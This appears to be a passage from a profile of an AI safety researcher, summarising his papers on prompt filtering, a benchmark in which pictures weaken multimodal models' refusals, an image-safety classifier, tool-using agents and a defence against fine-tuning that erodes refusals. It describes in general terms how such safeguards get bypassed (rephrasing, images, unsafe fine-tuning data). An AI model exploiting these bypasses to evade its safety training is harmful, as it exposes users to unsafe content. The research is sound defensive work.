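Another way to prevent unsafe images is to reject the prompt before the model generates anything. Some services block prompts that contain words on a forbidden list, but users can get around the list by rephrasing. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) keeps the list but compares meanings instead of words. Gu was the third of its six authors, who also included Torr.

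They trained a small extra layer on top of the image model's text encoder, the part that turns words into numbers. The training data paired each forbidden concept with an unsafe prompt and a harmless prompt with similar wording. For "murder", these could be "a man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed". Training moved the numbers for the concept closer to those for the unsafe prompt and further from those for the harmless one. The system blocks any prompt whose numbers are too close to those of a concept on the list, and its operator can edit the list without retraining.

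When prompts contained the forbidden word itself, Latent Guard classified 86.8% correctly and a plain word list 80.5%. When prompts used synonyms instead, the figures were 82.8% and 54.9%. On two outside collections of prompts, Latent Guard's accuracy was 79.4% and 70.1%, but it dropped to about 55% on both when Liu and colleagues cut its list of forbidden concepts to a tenth of its length. The check takes about a millisecond, but it depends on someone listing the right concepts in advance.

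### Pictures that weaken refusals

Multimodal language models raise the reverse problem, because their input includes pictures. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) measured whether such models still refuse harmful requests that come with a related picture. Gu was again third of six authors. The benchmark has 1,680 questions in 13 areas, including fraud, hate speech and health advice, and pairs each question with three pictures, for a total of 5,040 test cases. GPT-4 judged the answers, after three engineers had checked its judgements and found them about as good as their own.

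They tested 12 models and found most of them easy to mislead. The smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, then a leading open model, gave unsafe answers to 41% of the questions without a picture and 72% with the most effective kind of picture. These averages understate the effect because the model already failed at least 79% of the time without a picture in five of the areas, where "unsafe" means voicing a political opinion or giving legal, financial or medical advice without a disclaimer. In the other eight areas, its average rate of unsafe answers rose from about 11% to 56%.

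Liu and colleagues suspected, but did not directly test, that a relevant picture bypasses what a language model learned from text because the training that connects pictures to the model contains no safety examples. They also warned that some models scored well because they had misread the picture or misunderstood the question. A short instruction to refuse harmful requests cut LLaVA-1.5's rate from 77% to 16% on a smaller version of the benchmark, but it helped the other models less.

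These scores are now out of date, since all 12 models date from 2023 or earlier. In *MME-Safety*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 recent models on a new benchmark that also grades how severe each harm is and how well the text and the picture each conceal it. They compared the models' written reasoning with their final answers and concluded that multimodal models urgently need safety training that takes reasoning into account. Newer models therefore still have safety problems, but the two benchmarks are too different to show how much these models have improved on those in Gu's study.

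Gu also co-wrote many papers on attacks and jailbreaks, usually as last author or as one of several authors. Jailbreaks are inputs that get a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse.

### What a model should and should not generate

Gu combined these topics in *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (Gu, 2024) in April 2024, the month his lecture title changed. The survey set out five aims for models that produce text or images. He was the sole author and thanked Google's Responsible AI team for feedback.

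The first aim is to produce truthful content. Language models fall short of this when they invent facts, and image models when they add objects nobody asked for. The second is to avoid toxic content, including bias, which can appear even when the user's request is harmless. The third is to refuse harmful instructions, even when someone words them to get past the model's safety training. The fourth is not to leak training data, since attackers have recovered both text and pictures from trained models. The last is to make output identifiable, for instance with a hidden watermark, so that people can tell that a model made it and ideally which one.

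Gu wrote that the list is not comprehensive and that he chose five requirements that matter to both researchers and companies. His own work covers them unevenly. The h-space method mainly serves the second requirement, while Latent Guard and MM-SafetyBench serve the third. He was also the last author of a 2024 paper on tracing a picture to the model that made it, and a co-author of another on extracting training data from language models.

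One open problem Gu noted is that alignment methods treat human values as fixed, although those values change over time. He also wrote that the usual detectors of toxic content, such as Q16 and NudeNet, are not robust to adversarial input and cannot generalise to new kinds of toxic content. Li and his co-authors had used these two detectors to count unsafe pictures in the h-space study, so the true rates may differ from the reported ones.

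## What has he done at Google, and what has he said about AI risk?

Gu was writing with Google researchers before any record of him holding a post at Google. *Towards Robust Prompts on Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Beirami and colleagues, April 2023) studied how to prompt a vision-language model so that it works on unfamiliar pictures. Four of its six authors, Ahmad Beirami, Xuezhi Wang, Alex Beutel and Yao Qin, worked at Google Research, and the other two were Gu and Torr. Gu had expected to do his Google internship with Qin, so the project may have started during it, but the paper lists only Oxford as his affiliation and doesn't mention an internship.

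### Robust prompts

The model in this study converts a picture into a series of vectors and passes them, with some text, to a language model that continues the text. Two methods can teach it new classes without changing the model itself. In-context learning puts a few labelled pictures in front of the one to classify. Prompt learning replaces those examples with vectors tuned on a small labelled set.

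Because the set is small, the pictures the model is later given will often differ from it. They may be sketches instead of photographs, or show a kind of object that the set lacks. Gu and his co-authors took five photographs per class from ImageNet and tested the model on five variants of that dataset, including sketches, artistic renditions and corrupted photographs. Prompt learning did better than in-context learning on classes it was tuned on but worse on new ones, probably because the tuned vectors overfit to the classes in the set.

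Their remedy was to show the model the same picture three times, at widths of 224, 299 and 384 pixels, with tuned vectors in between:

$$V_{224},\; L_1,\; V_{299},\; L_2,\; V_{384},\; L_q \;\rightarrow\; \text{class}$$

Each $V$ is the picture at one size, and each $L$ is a group of tuned vectors. The table gives the model's accuracy, in per cent, when it chose among eight classes.

| Method | Renditions, familiar classes | Renditions, new classes | Sketches, familiar classes | Sketches, new classes |
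|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples or tuning | 67.52 | 64.46 | 72.30 | 76.29 |
| In-context learning, most similar examples | 50.99 | 45.59 | 48.77 | 61.23 |
| Prompt learning | 64.26 | 39.56 | 71.32 | 40.99 |
| Robust prompt learning | 74.55 | 64.27 | 84.56 | 64.94 |

The new method was the best of the four on familiar classes. It also recovered much of the performance that prompt learning loses on new classes, but the model with no examples or tuning still did better on those classes in five of the six datasets, including by 11 points on sketches.

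The case for using several sizes is also weak. When Gu and colleagues repeated the picture three times at the largest size, accuracy on sketches of familiar classes was 83.31%, so nearly all of the gain over ordinary prompt learning came from repetition. With 32 classes, repeating the picture at a single size beat using three sizes on five of six datasets. They tested only one model and trained each method once, on one random choice of classes. They acknowledged that the numbers could vary with that choice.

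### ShieldGemma 2

Gu's clearest published safety work with Google is ShieldGemma 2, a model that checks pictures for harmful content. Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues (2025) made it by further training a four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's openly available model. ShieldGemma 2 can screen pictures that people upload as well as those a model generates, whereas Latent Guard, from Gu's Oxford work, checks the prompt before an image model runs.

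The paper lists five of its 17 authors as "core contributors" and Gu among the other twelve, but doesn't describe what each person did. It cites seven works he wrote or co-wrote, including the h-space study and MM-SafetyBench, so his earlier research is clearly relevant to the project. The subject would fit his time on the Gemini Safety team, but Hamid Palangi, a co-author of his agent papers, also worked on it. No source ties the project to either of Gu's teams.

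The model takes a picture, a written policy and the question whether the picture violates that policy. Its default policies cover sexually explicit content, dangerous content (such as instructions for building a bomb) and gratuitous violence or gore. It returns a score between 0 and 1, computed from how likely the model is to answer "Yes" or "No":

$$p = \frac{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T)+\alpha}{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T)+\exp(LL(\text{No})/T)+2\alpha}$$

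$LL$ is the logarithm of the probability the model gives a word, and $T$ and $\alpha$ are settings. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75 with $T=1$ and $\alpha=0$. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.1 lowers the score to 0.7, closer to one half. Operators choose the score at which they block a picture, so a children's site can be stricter than a medical one.

The team used other models to prepare the training data. They had a generator list topics, settings, places and artistic styles for each policy, then combined entries from the lists into prompts, such as one for a pointillist painting of a man firing a rifle in a Marrakech market. Google's image generator Imagen made about 10,000 pictures per policy from these prompts. For real pictures, the team sampled a collection of about 10 billion web images, used a text classifier to find captions that suggested a violation,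 and kept 120,000 of the matches. They also made borderline pictures from prompts on which an earlier ShieldGemma model disagreed with a much larger judge based on Gemini. Gemini 2 Flash labelled the training pictures, which saved the team most of the human labelling but meant that ShieldGemma 2 could learn Gemini's mistakes.

Zeng and his co-authors compared the model with three others on about 500 generated pictures per policy. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged pictures that break the policy) with recall (the share of violating pictures that the model flags).

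| Model | Sexual | Dangerous | Violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 88.6 | 93.7 | 85.0 |
| Gemma 3, without the extra training | 82.5 | 84.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.3 | 91.0 | 57.3 |
| LlavaGuard 7B | 80.0 | 85.8 | 57.0 |

GPT-4o mini and LlavaGuard, an earlier image-safety model, caught every violent picture, but only about 40% of the pictures they flagged broke the policy. Leaving out the borderline pictures lowered ShieldGemma 2's scores on danger and violence by between two and three points but did not lower its score on sexual content.

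This test favours ShieldGemma 2, since the pictures came from Google's own generation process and the labels followed the policies the model had learned. On 603 pictures from an outside collection, which the team relabelled to fit its policies, ShieldGemma 2's F1 score for sexual content was 64.2, still the best result, ahead of 57.1 for GPT-4o mini. It wrongly flagged 4.1% of harmless pictures as violent, against 37.5% for GPT-4o mini, but wrongly flagged slightly more harmless pictures as dangerous than GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 did. It caught all the dangerous pictures and those two caught 80%, though few dangerous pictures remained after the relabelling.

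The team did not design ShieldGemma 2 for harm that arises when a harmless picture is combined with the words written on it, or for pictures in the middle of a conversation. Gu had worked on the problem of words in pictures at Oxford, so he knew the first of these gaps well. *Guarding with Judgment*, a paper on multimodal safety from November 2026, cites ShieldGemma 2.

### Agents that use tools and make plans

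Gu's other Google papers from 2025 are about making agents more capable and reliable. In *Magnet*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to call software functions over several turns of a conversation. They thanked colleagues from Google Cloud AI Research, which supports reading "CAIR" as that team's abbreviation.

Models often failed at such conversations because a request can require a step that the user never mentions. If someone asks how many kilometres it is from San Francisco to San Mateo, the model may need one function to get the distance in miles and another to convert it. In other cases, the user leaves out the destination, and the model should ask for it instead of guessing.

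Yin and his co-authors built training conversations that contain these difficulties. They collected 5,011 functions and linked two functions when one's output could serve as the other's input. A random walk along the links gave a plausible sequence of calls. They then merged some turns, inserted unmentioned steps and removed some information that the calls needed. A language model wrote a user request for each turn and filled in the function calls. Gemini 1.5 Pro then wrote the full conversation, with the correct calls as hints. The team also used misleading hints to produce faulty conversations, so that the model being trained could learn to prefer the good ones.

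After this training, Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 14 billion parameters, succeeded on 37.88% of multi-turn tasks in a standard benchmark, up from 5.38%. Its teacher, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 20.75%. The model could outperform its teacher because of the hints. Before training on the faulty conversations, the model scored 33.38% when the teacher had seen the correct calls and 18.88% when the teacher had not.

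*PlanGEN*, by Parmar, Liu and colleagues (2025), divides planning among three agents without changing the underlying model. A "constraint agent" lists what a solution must satisfy, such as fitting everyone's free hours when scheduling a meeting. A "verification agent" checks each plan against the list and scores it from −100 to 100. A "selection agent" picks one of three search methods for producing a better plan. The simplest method, best-of-N, writes several plans and keeps the one with the highest score.

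The selection agent balances methods that have worked against methods that it has hardly tried. The core of its rule for a method $a$ is

$$\frac{R(a)}{N(a)} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(T+1)}{N(a)}}$$

where $R(a)$ is the method's total reward so far, $N(a)$ is how often the agent has chosen it, and $T$ is the number of trials. The second term shrinks as the agent uses a method more. Further terms add a language model's guess about which method suits the problem and a bonus for methods that recover from failures.

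With Gemini 1.5 Pro in every role, the best-of-N version solved 60.70% of calendar-scheduling problems, about 10 points more than a baseline in which the model repeatedly criticised and revised its own answer. The selection agent contributed less. It helped most on the hardest scheduling problems, but on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the full system scored 59.6%, compared with about 59% for the baseline. Checking plans against explicit constraints seems more useful, though the same model does the planning and the checking, so it may miss its own mistakes.

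Neither study tested whether an agent refuses a harmful task or resists someone who tries to misuse it. Magnet comes closest to a safety question by teaching a model to ask for missing information. Both studies focus on reliability, which fits the description of Gu's job in San Pablo's biography.

### Work with Oxford and Munich

Gu kept up his university research alongside the Google papers. The dblp bibliography lists twelve new preprints by him from September to December 2025. Torr or Tresp co-wrote nine of them, and neither Palangi nor Pfister co-wrote any. Some of this university work is about the misuse of agents. *Deep Research Brings Deeper Harm*, written with both Torr and Tresp, covers agents that carry out long research tasks, and another paper, written with Torr, is about whether one individual can manipulate the joint decision of several agents. As of February 2026, the bibliography's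 only entry dated 2026 was the journal article on camouflaged objects.

Several of the late 2025 papers propose defences. Gu and Tresp worked on making multimodal models forget particular visual concepts, and Gu and Torr worked on an efficient way to detect jailbreaks. Customers often fine-tune a released language model for their own task, which can weaken its refusals even when the new training data is harmless. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. Gu, listed under Oxford, was the fifth of its seven authors, and Torr was the sixth.

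Their method, GuardSpace, builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a model's weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small correction $BA$ to add to it. Zhang and his co-authors first fed the model several hundred harmful prompts and recorded the inputs $X$ that reached each layer. They used these inputs to work out which parts of $W$ matter most to the model's behaviour on such prompts. They froze those parts and started the correction from the least important ones.

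They then multiplied the correction by a matrix $P$ that removes every direction in which the harmful prompts produce any activity, so that $PX = 0$. For those prompts, the layer's output stays the same however training changes $A$ and $B$:

$$(W' + BAP)X = W'X$$

$W'$ is the frozen part of the weights. For example, if harmful prompts activated only two of three directions in a layer, fine-tuning could change only how the layer responds to the third. The guarantee covers the recorded prompts and extends to new ones only as far as they activate the same directions.

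Zhang and his co-authors fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from 2023, on school mathematics problems, once with clean data and once with data in which 10% of the examples were unsafe. The table shows the results. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 13.8% of the problems, and an automatic classifier flagged 2.4% of its answers to malicious prompts as unsafe.

| Method | Unsafe answers, clean data | Unsafe answers, 10% unsafe data | Problems solved, 10% unsafe data |
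|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 8.8% | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| AsFT, the best earlier defence | 2.4% | 14.4% | 26.0% |
| GuardSpace | 2.8% | 3.6% | 28.0% |

GuardSpace has a large advantage when the data contains unsafe examples, but none over AsFT when it doesn't. Nearly all the protection comes from $P$. Removing it raised the share of unsafe answers to 52%, while removing the special starting point raised it only to 5.2%. With 120 harmful prompts instead of 520, 24.8% of answers were unsafe, but with more than about 220 the share levelled off at between 4% and 6%. Which dataset the prompts came from made little difference. Gemma 2, another open model, solved 70.2% of the problems after fine-tuning with GuardSpace, down from 77.2% before any fine-tuning.

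### His statement on existential safety

Gu's most direct statement about AI risk is on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit working on large-scale risks from technology. Asked why he cares about AI existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, he said responsible development and deployment of AI is "crucial for safeguarding humanity's future". He said developers should put safety, reliability and ethics first because AI is becoming part of more areas of life. He also hoped that advocating for existential safety would build public trust and encourage transparency and accountability.

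His answer was very general. He did not describe how AI could cause a catastrophe, how likely one is or what kind of system would be dangerous. Most of his reasons would apply equally to non-catastrophic harms, such as bias in a hiring tool.

Gu cites responsible generative AI as an example of relevant research, particularly his techniques for text-to-image generation. That work, such as the h-space method, addresses harms that image generators already cause, and he did not explain how preventing them would reduce existential risk. Learning to steer a model through its internal representations might help people control more powerful systems, but he did not make that argument in the statement.

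He then said his long-term goal was "Responsible AI", covering the interpretability, robustness, privacy and safety of systems that see, reason and control robots, and their "fusion towards General Intelligence Systems". Although this is the most forward-looking part of the statement, he probably didn't write it with existential risk in mind, since nearly the same wording appears on his Oxford staff page.

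His lecture in Peru in August 2025 had a similar focus. In the abstract, he described key safety challenges in generative AI as detecting harmful prompts, removing inappropriate content, tracing problematic images to their source, and stopping images from misleading or jailbreaking multimodal models. All of these concern models already in use. The abstract, the Future of Life Institute statement, and his Oxford and San Pablo biographies contain no views on how governments should regulate AI, when AI might match human abilities, or whether people could lose control of it.
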